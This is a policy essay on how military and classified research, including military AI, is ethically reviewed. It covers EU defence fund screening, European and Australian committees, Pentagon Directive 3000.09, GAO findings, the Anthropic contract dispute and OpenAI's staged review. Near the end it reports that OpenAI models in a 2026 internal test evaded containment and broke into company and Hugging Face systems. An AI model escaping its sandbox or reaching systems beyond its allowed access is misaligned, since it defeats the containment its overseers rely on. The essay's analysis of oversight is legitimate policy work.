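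The Food and Drug Administration is a civilian agency that, according to the National Academies, examines companies' confidential data, keeps its reviewers independent of the companies, and can keep a drug off the market. When the Academies wrote, it had recently committed to publishing a standard summary of its reasons for each approval, with the scientific evidence separate from the reviewers' opinions. It publishes nothing when it refuses approval, so the company can revise or drop the drug without revealing much. A military agency could publish similar summaries with the sensitive parts removed. If the government had done this for the model bomb, the public would have known how its lawyers read the clause on weapons. It would be a mistake for a military agency to keep its refusals secret too, because outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers ever refuse anything.

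The comparison with drug review also shows a weakness in the legal review of weapons. The Pentagon's weapons lawyers look at normal and expected use, and are not required to consider other uses. Drug reviewers concentrate on the use a company proposes, though they may mention others. The National Academies thought that reviewers of military research would often have to consider other uses.

### Inspectors general and congressional committees

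Some people outside a secret program already have clearance to review it. An inspector general can examine the program without its manager's permission, and congressional committees control its money. The inspector general's audit of Total Information Awareness (TIA) is the best documented example in this field. The auditors established facts that people without clearance could hardly have proved, such as the Army's early testing of the prototype.

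TIA was not secret, however, and the audit followed months of public argument. An inspector general is also better at finding out whether officials followed a procedure than at judging whether a lawful program is a bad idea. An audit of the biodefense projects might have shown which lawyers saw each project and when, but it would have been less useful for determining whether the treaty's drafters would have regarded the model as a bomb.

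Congress can decide that sort of question and enforce the answer. It ended most of TIA's funding after a public campaign, but the committees that reportedly knew about the biodefense research took no public action before the newspaper story appeared. They may have objected in private, or they may have examined the projects and agreed with them. A member worried about a secret program cannot give a speech about it, ask constituents about it or consult an expert who lacks a clearance. Members could read dozens of outside analyses of TIA, but they would have had to rely mainly on the agencies' own account of the bomb.

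## Ethics review of defense research in Europe and Australia

The Pentagon's binding reviews cover experiments on people, finished weapons and compliance with treaties. The European Union's rule is broader on paper, requiring it to reject any proposal to its defense research fund that is not ethically acceptable, whatever the subject. France, Britain and Australia rely mostly on advice, although one British committee can refuse studies on people.

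| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewers | What they examine | Whether a refusal binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund screening | European Commission | Research and development proposals | Yes, but the Commission decides and the experts assist |
| French Defence Ethics Committee | Minister for the armed forces | General questions about military technology | No |
| British research ethics committee | Ministry of Defence | Plans for studies on people | Yes |
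| British AI ethics panel | Ministry of Defence | AI policy and principles | No |
| Australian method for ethical AI | Nobody, since project teams assess themselves | The team's own project | No |

### How the European Defence Fund screens proposals

The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays groups of companies, universities and laboratories from several countries to develop military technology together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages it. The fund has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027 and was supporting 162 projects by mid-2025, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025). The projects include missile interceptors, drones and a patrol ship. Unlike DARPA, the EDF can pay for work beyond the prototype, including certification, so its reviewers may see designs much closer to use.

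The fund's founding law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under its ethics article and the Commission's procedures, a proposal goes through these steps:

1. The applicants assess the ethics of their own project by answering a questionnaire.
2. Before signing a funding agreement, the Commission screens the proposal with the help of independent experts.
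3. The Commission clears the proposal, clears it with conditions, or withholds clearance.
4. A proposal without clearance gets a longer ethics assessment.
5. The Commission writes any conditions into the funding agreement and rejects a proposal that it considers unacceptable.

None of the advisers to DARPA programs had a power like the fifth step to back up their advice. But that power belongs to the Commission, which the regulation does not require to follow the experts' advice. The department that runs the screening is also responsible for strengthening Europe's defense industry. The American policy on dangerous biology has a similar weakness.

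### What applicants must disclose

The questionnaire covers the usual research ethics subjects, such as volunteers, personal data, animals and the environment, and adds questions about weapons. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) tells applicants who plan to use AI in a weapon to identify which functions would be automatic. They must also say whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate, and whether any self-protection mode could reliably distinguish threats from everything else. In each case they must justify the need and explain how people would keep meaningful control.

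The answers become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check them later in a review or an audit. It can therefore hold a company to a promise that an operator will confirm every target. The published goals for DARPA's undersea pump included no such commitment on sea life.

The checklist leaves out a useful question for defense projects, which the guide marks as applying only to Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research program. Applicants to that program must say whether an AI system could harm society through its intended use or "plausible alternative uses", such as mass surveillance. The guide also has a general section on misuse for all EU programs and an instruction for everyone who works on AI to consider harm to society. A careful defense company would therefore probably raise the subject anyway, but a careless one is less likely to, even though military surveillance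 software is an obvious candidate for resale to the police.

### The ban on funding some autonomous weapons

The regulation also excludes some work without requiring an ethical judgment. The EDF cannot fund weapons that international law prohibits, or lethal autonomous weapons for attacking people that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over target selection and the decision to attack. The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble, and the European Parliament added the ban during negotiations. All 27 member governments voted for the final text. Turek (2024) describes the regulation in *The European Defence Fund* as the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

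The negotiators weakened Parliament's original wording, which covered weapons "without meaningful human control", so that the final version covers only weapons without the *possibility* of such control. Suppose a drone has one mode in which an operator approves each strike and another in which it attacks on its own. Its makers could argue that the first mode makes the project eligible, even if they expect armies to use the second. The limitation to "strikes against humans" is also unclear. A missile that finds and destroys tanks by itself is aimed at vehicles, but they usually have people inside.

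The regulation exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures, and it does not define meaningful human control. Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, recommends that EDF officials explain in international discussions how they apply the requirement for meaningful human control. This would help because the term could mean anything from approving each shot to only switching the system on.

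The ban applies only to EU funding, so a member country could still develop the same weapon with its own budget.

The European Commission can set a stricter limit than the regulation when it invites proposals. Its *Call for EDF development actions implemented via actual cost grants* (2024) sought designs for an armored infantry vehicle that a remote operator might eventually control. The call allowed the vehicle to detect, identify and track threats automatically, but said the firing of any of its weapons "must always remain under human control". This requirement is simpler than the regulation's and covers every kind of target, and applicants knew about it before they started designing. The call also invited proposals for a close-combat missile system with automated help in finding targets. The functional requirements for that system include no equivalent sentence, although the general ban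 still applies.

Military needs largely determine the content of these calls. The Commission drafts the topics with help from national governments and their experts, and ethics experts review the proposals submitted in response. As with DARPA's Insect Allies program, a reviewer who thinks the call itself was a mistake becomes involved after it has been issued.

### Who the experts are

The Commission appoints the experts. Under the regulation, they should have varied backgrounds, know defense ethics, and represent as many nationalities as possible. The Commission should look for candidates in defense ministries, other government bodies, universities, research institutes, business associations and defense companies. The regulation does not mention humanitarian or peace organizations, but the Commission's call for experts is open, so a qualified member of one could apply.

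Every expert needs a security clearance from a national government, which lets them read sensitive proposals. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) reports that this requirement reduces the number of eligible experts. It has excluded former defense staff who now freelance, for example, and smaller countries supply too few experts. The governments that grant the clearances are also the likely customers for the technology.

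Experts can open a proposal only after signing a contract, and must then declare that they have no conflict of interest in it. The EU normally publishes the names of people who evaluate its grants, but the European Defence Fund (EDF) regulation keeps the names of the fund's experts secret. A committee of member governments sees the list once a year.

The secrecy led the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, to examine how the Commission prevents conflicts of interest. She found in her *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, issued in December 2024, that the Commission relied largely on what the experts chose to tell it and did not systematically ask about their investments or families. She inspected nine internal notes about possible conflicts. The Commission had removed the expert from the proposal in all nine cases, but only two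 of the notes recorded a full assessment.

The European Commission responded in *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement* that it would ask experts about family connections to the defense industry and direct investments in defense companies, and would use software to compare their answers with the list of applicants. Experts will not have to say how much they have invested. Anjinho (2025), the next Ombudsman, thanked the Commission for its "genuine efforts". Because the inquiry was about conflicts of interest, we cannot tell from it whether the experts' ethical judgments were sound.

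### 142 proposals screened, six assessed

The Commission screened 142 proposals from the calls of 2021 to 2023, and six of them, about 4%, went on to a full ethics assessment, according to its interim evaluation. In the evaluation, the Commission does not say how many proposals it cleared with conditions, what the conditions were, or whether it refused any.

Commission slides posted by SBRA, a Belgian website, show that applicants submitted 514 proposals over the three years and that the Commission selected 157. The Commission therefore screened far fewer proposals than it received, and probably looked mainly at those already selected on technical merit. The number screened is slightly lower than the number selected, perhaps because the two sources count projects differently.

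The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a campaign group, had objected early on that the independent check would come only after a project had qualified for support, just before the grant was signed, according to Science|Business' *EU defence fund needs greater ethical and political scrutiny, peace groups say*. Checking only the likely winners saves work, and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does the same. But an average EDF project has 19 participants from eight countries, and some projects also depend on money from national governments. Refusing a project so late would disappoint many people, including several defense ministries.

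A rate of 4% does not show that the screening is lenient, because applicants knew the questions in advance and may have removed the worst features themselves. The number of conditional clearances would be more informative, since a screening is most likely to change a project by imposing conditions. Stanford's panel reported how often it asked applicants for a response, but the EDF has published nothing comparable. The regulation lets the Commission stop work or have it redesigned, but the public figures support only "concerns only recorded" on the scale of four outcomes.

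Delay is the usual argument against binding review, and the EDF offers some evidence about it. For the 2023 calls, an average of 213 days passed between telling applicants the results and signing the grants. The evaluation attributes the slow pace to security arrangements and to agreeing who will pay the remaining costs, and does not list ethics screening as a cause. A legally binding review can apparently fit into a defense funding schedule, although a superficial review would fit just as easily.

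### The critics' charge and the Commission's answer

ENAAT and Centre Delàs, a peace research center in Barcelona, studied six projects from the first year of funding. They described the self-assessments, written mainly by corporations, as "basically a box-ticking exercise" (ENAAT, 2025). They also found it suspicious that no company had been excluded from the 2021 call under the EU's financial rules. This second point is weak because those rules are separate from the ethics screening, and perhaps no company deserved exclusion.

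The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. In May 2024, ENAAT asked the Commission for all its documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects funded in the first two years. The group appealed for three documents the Commission had identified but not released, arguing that the public needed evidence that new weapons respected international law, according to the correspondence published as ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. The Commission issued its final decision that August, and the following year's report still complained about a lack of transparency. The European Ombudsman had also noted in an earlier letter that the screening results were not public.

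In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission said that publishing the experts' names would expose them to pressure and reveal their expertise in a sensitive field. Some topics attract so few proposals that outsiders could work out who had judged which one. The Commission added that its conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those of other EU programs and that member governments can inspect the list of experts. On the screening itself, it told the European Parliament that it would reject unacceptable projects, according to IEU Monitoring.

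These are good reasons to keep names and designs secret, but not to withhold totals. The Commission could report, for example, that it had attached conditions to 20 proposals, eight of them about human control of weapons, and refused one, without identifying an expert or revealing a weapon's design. The regulation requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", and publishing only two totals for three years of funding is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

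### France's Defence Ethics Committee

Florence Parly, then France's minister for the armed forces, launched the Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020 and appointed its 18 civilian and military members. It is a standing body, unlike a DARPA panel, which ends with its program. The committee writes opinions on broad questions and publishes its reasoning, but it does not approve individual projects and has no power to refuse them.

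Its first published opinion, in December 2020, dealt with "augmented" soldiers, whose abilities might be improved by drugs, implants or other techniques. The committee thought France should continue research to avoid falling behind its adversaries, but that the armed forces should not use augmentations that would deprive soldiers of their free will or control over the use of force, alter their genes, or prevent their return to civilian life.

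Parly accepted the committee's distinction. She said France would take Iron Man's armor but not Spider-Man's genetic mutation, meaning that it would look first for equipment a soldier can take off. She also warned that other countries might have fewer scruples, and the ministry kept the option of further research.

In 2021 the committee published an opinion advising France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would act outside human command, but to allow weapons with some autonomous functions under strict conditions. French diplomats have used the same distinction in United Nations talks. Parly had already rejected fully autonomous weapons in 2019, so the opinion made an existing ministry policy more precise. Opposing something the ministry wanted to build would be a harder test for the committee.

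### Britain's two committees

The Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee reviews studies on people that the British ministry conducts or sponsors. Researchers cannot start without its approval. Like the American human-subjects boards, it protects the volunteers in a study. Soldiers especially need this protection because they may find it hard to decline a request that seems to come from a commanding officer.

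The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel covers a wider subject but has much less power, since it does not approve projects and cannot stop them. Its members include outside specialists in AI, law and military ethics, and a senior ministry official has chaired it. The panel advised on the ethical principles in the ministry's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*.

Suppose the ministry wants to test software that recommends targets, using 20 soldiers as operators. The research ethics committee could refuse the test if the soldiers had not freely consented or if the sessions were likely to harm them. It would have far less reason to consider the people the software might later identify as targets. The AI panel could discuss those people, but only as an adviser, and only if the ministry told it about the software.

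In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on autonomous weapons urged the government to have the panel examine how the armed forces apply the principles in practice, and to publish the panel's agendas and minutes. Publishing them would make it easier to see whether the ministry follows the panel's advice, but would not give the panel a veto.

### Australia's method for ethical AI

Australia's contribution is a set of tools for project teams. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from the defense department's science agency, grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra that brought together people from the military, universities, industry and government. It groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and offers three tools:

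- a checklist of questions for the developers of an AI system
- a risk matrix, in which the team lists each ethical risk, what it will do about it and who is responsible
- a longer legal and ethical plan, which a contractor would write for a riskier project

The risk matrix is the most practical of these because it makes a named person responsible for each problem. If a system might mistake an ambulance for a military truck, for instance, that person has to test for the error and report the result. URSA's advisers recommended a similar written record of ethical concerns.

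But the method has no independent reviewer and no procedure for refusing a project, so a team could fill in the matrix honestly, find a serious risk and still proceed. The report also stated that it did not represent official government policy.

In a case study published the same year, researchers applied the method to a command-and-control system that was still only a concept. Because the system had not been built and one of the researchers had helped write the method, the study showed that people could complete the forms, but not whether a contractor with a deadline would change a design in response.

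## Review of military and classified AI in the United States

Like Australia's defense department, the Pentagon leaves most of the ethical review of its AI to the teams that build or buy it. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons, but they don't have to approve a general-purpose model that summarizes intelligence or suggests targets, even if it runs on a secret network.

In February 2020, the secretary of defense adopted five general ethical principles for AI: systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a surveillance drone, this means roughly that people remain answerable for its use, that its makers look for unintended bias, can explain how it works and test it for the job it will do, and that someone can switch it off. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, a 2022 plan turned the principles into 64 tasks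 called "Responsible AI" and left the military services and defense agencies to carry them out. The intelligence agencies also adopted similar principles in 2020, but neither set provides for a reviewer who can refuse a system.

### Directive 3000.09

The main exception is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the 2023 version, such a weapon goes through these steps:

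1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it.
2. The developers test it under realistic conditions, and lawyers review it.
3. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
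4. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

This review is binding and begins earlier than the ordinary legal review of weapons. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that they approve each strike.

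The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. It also does not cover software that only gives advice. If an officer used a language model to turn a thousand intelligence reports into a list of 50 buildings to bomb, then chose targets from that list, this would not count as using an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on each building. The directive did not cover DARPA's URSA drone either, because the drone would only have reported on who seemed hostile.

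*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that officials and experts also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and it recommends updating the definitions. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to revise the directive, and told it to review the text every year after that. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, and Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, consider an update sensible but say its value depends on what it contains (*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

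### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For a time, a broader set of rules covered AI that was not a weapon. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and the White House issued a framework to go with it. The framework's rules depended on what a system was used for, so they could apply to a language model as well as a missile. It banned a few uses, such as targeting people for exercising their constitutional rights or removing humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep an inventory, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements.

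The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" after 19 months. It ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both by September 3. Because the annex is classified, outsiders will not be able to read all of the new rules. There is no public confirmation that the policy has been issued.

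Until it appears, the memorandum's principles are the best guide. Agencies must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they may not use it for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance. Under Biden, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, tested frontier models that their makers volunteered. Nguyen observes that the new memorandum moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. This could make testing more thorough, because agencies can demand more as paying customers than they could through a volunteer program, but the testers would belong to the agencies that want the model.

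Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed, while Horowitz sees more continuity than change. Both descriptions are reasonable. Both presidents' policies include human accountability and testing, but the new memorandum has no equivalent of the 2024 list of high-impact uses, which identified when agencies should slow down.

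### The AI-first strategy and the renamed office

The Pentagon had already changed direction in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy calling for an "AI first" fighting force. The strategy set new timelines for AI development and put the department on what GAO calls a wartime footing. The department's 2020 principles had described "Responsible AI" in terms of its own staff's duties, and the strategy expanded the term to also include choosing models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses.

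The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), created in 2022, was in charge of both adopting AI and overseeing its responsible use. Its authority was unclear for years. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General reported that the directive setting out the office's role was still a draft that June. The Pentagon has since issued one. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense moved the office from his direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. An official with concerns about a system now has to go through the under secretary to reach the deputy secretary.

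The office is now called the Super Intelligence Office, because an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order did not change existing AI regulations. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office also redesigned its website, which now names only two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and battlefield intelligence. A former official told Vincent that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Outsiders can hardly hold a program's managers accountable without knowing who they are.

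### What GAO found

GAO's study, which a Senate committee requested in 2024, took about two years. The auditors interviewed officials, read Defense Department guidance and surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: its five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies. Each answered questions about one AI system, and the systems included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO received the answers between June 12 and August 14, 2025.

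| Subject | Answers from the ten organizations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output | Seven planned it, three did not know |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | Four said that none of the system's requirements did |

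The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the sample covers less than 3% of them. GAO warned against generalizing from it, and the organizations were describing their own systems. The three that did not know whether anyone would monitor their system are still worth taking seriously, because an organization has little reason to exaggerate its ignorance. It was evidently easier to create an oversight body than to make it part of a system's requirements.

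The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy's push for speed cannot have caused the gaps the survey found.

According to the study, the Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for this work since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that working together would have helped solve. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight. These difficulties were administrative and do not show that the pause made any system dangerous.

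A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but only three had been filled by February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the others while it was being restructured. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staff, which were still open in May 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the department agreed to both new recommendations in an email. Neither has a completion date, and the delay on the older recommendations suggests that carrying them out may take years.

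### How a review lapses

The council stopped meeting, though nobody abolished it. Its organizers told GAO that they were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Both were sensible uses of their time, and nobody had to argue that the council was unnecessary. No charter set how often the council should meet, so it broke no rule by lapsing. It still has no such charter, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

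The council also did not approve projects, so none had to wait for it. When an advisory body stops meeting, developers can continue their work, and only the people who wanted advice notice. By contrast, if the officials who review autonomous weapons stopped meeting, a new weapon could not proceed without a waiver, and its developers would soon complain.

The empty positions had a similar effect. On paper, the department had a ten-person team with an ethicist. Leaving those jobs vacant did not require a decision that someone might have questioned, as removing them would have. The move to a lower level of the Pentagon then gave the department a reason to delay hiring.

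Openly abolishing oversight attracts much more attention than pausing it. When Trump rescinded the 2024 framework, Senator Elizabeth Warren promptly demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. GAO's account of the council's pause came out nearly two years after it began, and only because senators had happened to request a study beforehand.

### The arguments about speed

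The administration argues that slow adoption is itself dangerous because rivals are building military AI with little regard for human oversight and American personnel have worse tools at work than the public can buy. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House says the Biden memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them depend on single suppliers. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, rejects the idea that the 2025 reorganization buried the office. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he says the move helped it deliver technology faster.

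Critics doubt that the memorandum's safeguards will be real. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Horowitz is more sympathetic to the text but questions whether people will trust this White House to apply it. He argues that making commanders accountable works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks.

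The case for moving quickly is strongest for routine work such as drafting supply reports, where a slightly unreliable model does little harm and a long review would waste time. The case is much weaker for choosing targets or people to monitor, where a mistake could kill someone or expose them to secret surveillance.

It also poorly explains what GAO found. Seven more employees would not have slowed a department of this size, and the officials who missed the council said they wanted its help. The 2022 plan had promoted Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that soldiers use systems they trust. Without the council, each service had to solve shared problems on its own. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already recommended in April that agencies start collecting and applying lessons from their AI purchases.

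### The Anthropic dispute

The AI company Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its model Claude by contract. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

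Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government could have bought another model instead. In court, government lawyers described narrower limits, under which contractors could, for example, still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

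Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court blocked one designation in March and later described the government's record of its reasons as "slim". In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25, finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to hear the case.

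Both sides have a serious argument. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier objects to it. But "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers say it means, as it did for the model of a biological bomb that became public in 2001. Nguyen thinks the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. He would give that authority to Congress.

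A contract can keep a model out of a particular use if the customer honors it, but it cannot stop the government from getting the same service elsewhere, and Nguyen reports that the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. It is not publicly known whether the department wanted Claude for either banned purpose. If it did, the likely result on the scale of four outcomes would be "work moved elsewhere". Contractual limits are also hard to enforce on a classified network, because a supplier that cannot see how people use its model will not know when they break the terms.

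Since June, federal contracts have been moving in the opposite direction. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects these principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A supplier that wants to influence how the military uses its model will therefore have to do so mainly before signing, while it can still decline to sell.

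### Older methods for a classified frontier model

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to install a frontier model on a secret network to read intercepted messages and rank people for closer surveillance. Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the model is not a weapon. The 2024 framework might have covered it but is no longer in effect. Several methods from older reviews could help.

The agency could start by bringing in cleared reviewers from outside the program. The 1997 rules for secret experiments on people already require a cleared outsider on every review board. Besides a clearance and documents, reviewers of an AI model would need to use the model on the secret network, with realistic data and enough computing power to test it properly, and they would need information from the supplier. The Air Force told GAO that suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms,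 and the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Both problems would hamper outside reviewers even more than the services' own staff.

Trump's memorandum orders the creation of a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security problems. The agency could draw reviewers from this reserve, which may make them easier to find. But many leading experts work for AI companies or own shares in them, so the agency should ask reviewers about their financial interests, as the European Commission has agreed to do for its defense experts. It should also avoid assigning reviewers to models made by their employers or their employers' competitors.

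A written record would be cheaper. It should state what the agency will use the model for, which version it tested, what went wrong in the tests, and who accepted each remaining risk. Unlike a missile, a model may change every few months, so a record written at the time of purchase can soon be out of date. Under the memorandum, suppliers now need the government's approval for any material change to a model. Each approval could require a new entry in the record and a repeat of the most important tests.

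None of this would stop a bad deployment unless someone had the power to refuse it. Directive 3000.09 shows that the Pentagon can accept a binding decision before a system reaches its users. Whether a general-purpose model needs approval should depend on its use, as it did in the 2024 framework. Summarizing a training manual would need no approval, but ranking people for surveillance would. The deciding official should not work for the office that wants the model and should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days. In an emergency, a commander could get a temporary waiver.

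The administration already allows exceptions of up to a year for agencies that need to keep working with a company excluded under the memorandum. The agency's head must report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The same rule could apply when an agency deploys a model without completing its tests.

Congress would still have to rely on the executive branch to report honestly. A president can cancel a reporting requirement that exists only in a memorandum, so a law would last longer. The defense authorization act for 2025 already requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and Congress could broaden the requirement to cover other high-risk uses of AI. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved a bill with new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel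 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and Congress could try to add the broader requirement to that bill.

Individual members of Congress have much less power. In October 2026, the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing on AI in military operations, covering document retention, supplier contracts and cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The minority cannot issue a subpoena on its own. An annual report required by law would be due regardless of which party asked for it.

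The committees would need staff with security clearances who understand the technology well enough to notice a missing answer. Much of the report could be public, like the totals that the European Defence Fund could release. It could give the number of high-risk uses that officials approved, changed and refused, and the number of waivers. It should also include the number of filled oversight positions and the date each review body last met.

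## What AI companies could adopt

Companies that build frontier models keep their work almost as secret as a classified program. The National Academies noted in 2014 that many industrial laboratories also keep as much secret as they can, for commercial reasons. They thought companies' experience handling ethical questions in secrecy might help the military. AI companies could now learn from the military's experience.

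AI companies and DARPA differ in ways that affect a review. DARPA can withhold money from a research team it funds, while a company that reviews its own model has no outside funder waiting for the result. DARPA also knows roughly what it has ordered, but nobody knows exactly what a frontier model can do until the company has trained it, and tests can miss abilities even then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European AI rules, therefore treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

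A model can also do damage before its release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, so a pre-release review would never have examined it.

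### How OpenAI reviews a model

On November 18, 2026, the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese report describes them in detail:

1. **Research.** Staff train and test the model in sealed environments without internet access. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring at this stage, because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself.
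2. **Internal use.** Employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.
3. **Release.** The company runs more tests and publishes the results. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

A model has to pass a safety review of its behavior and the safeguards around it before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI can stop the training or cancel the release. The review before internal use is the most valuable addition because internal use first gives a model access to important systems. DARPA has little need for this review because it does not use its prototypes to run its own offices.

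OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and the leaders decide. Its review can therefore bind the engineers but not the executives.

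OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now the company is promising careful documentation rather than the kind of proof expected in aviation.

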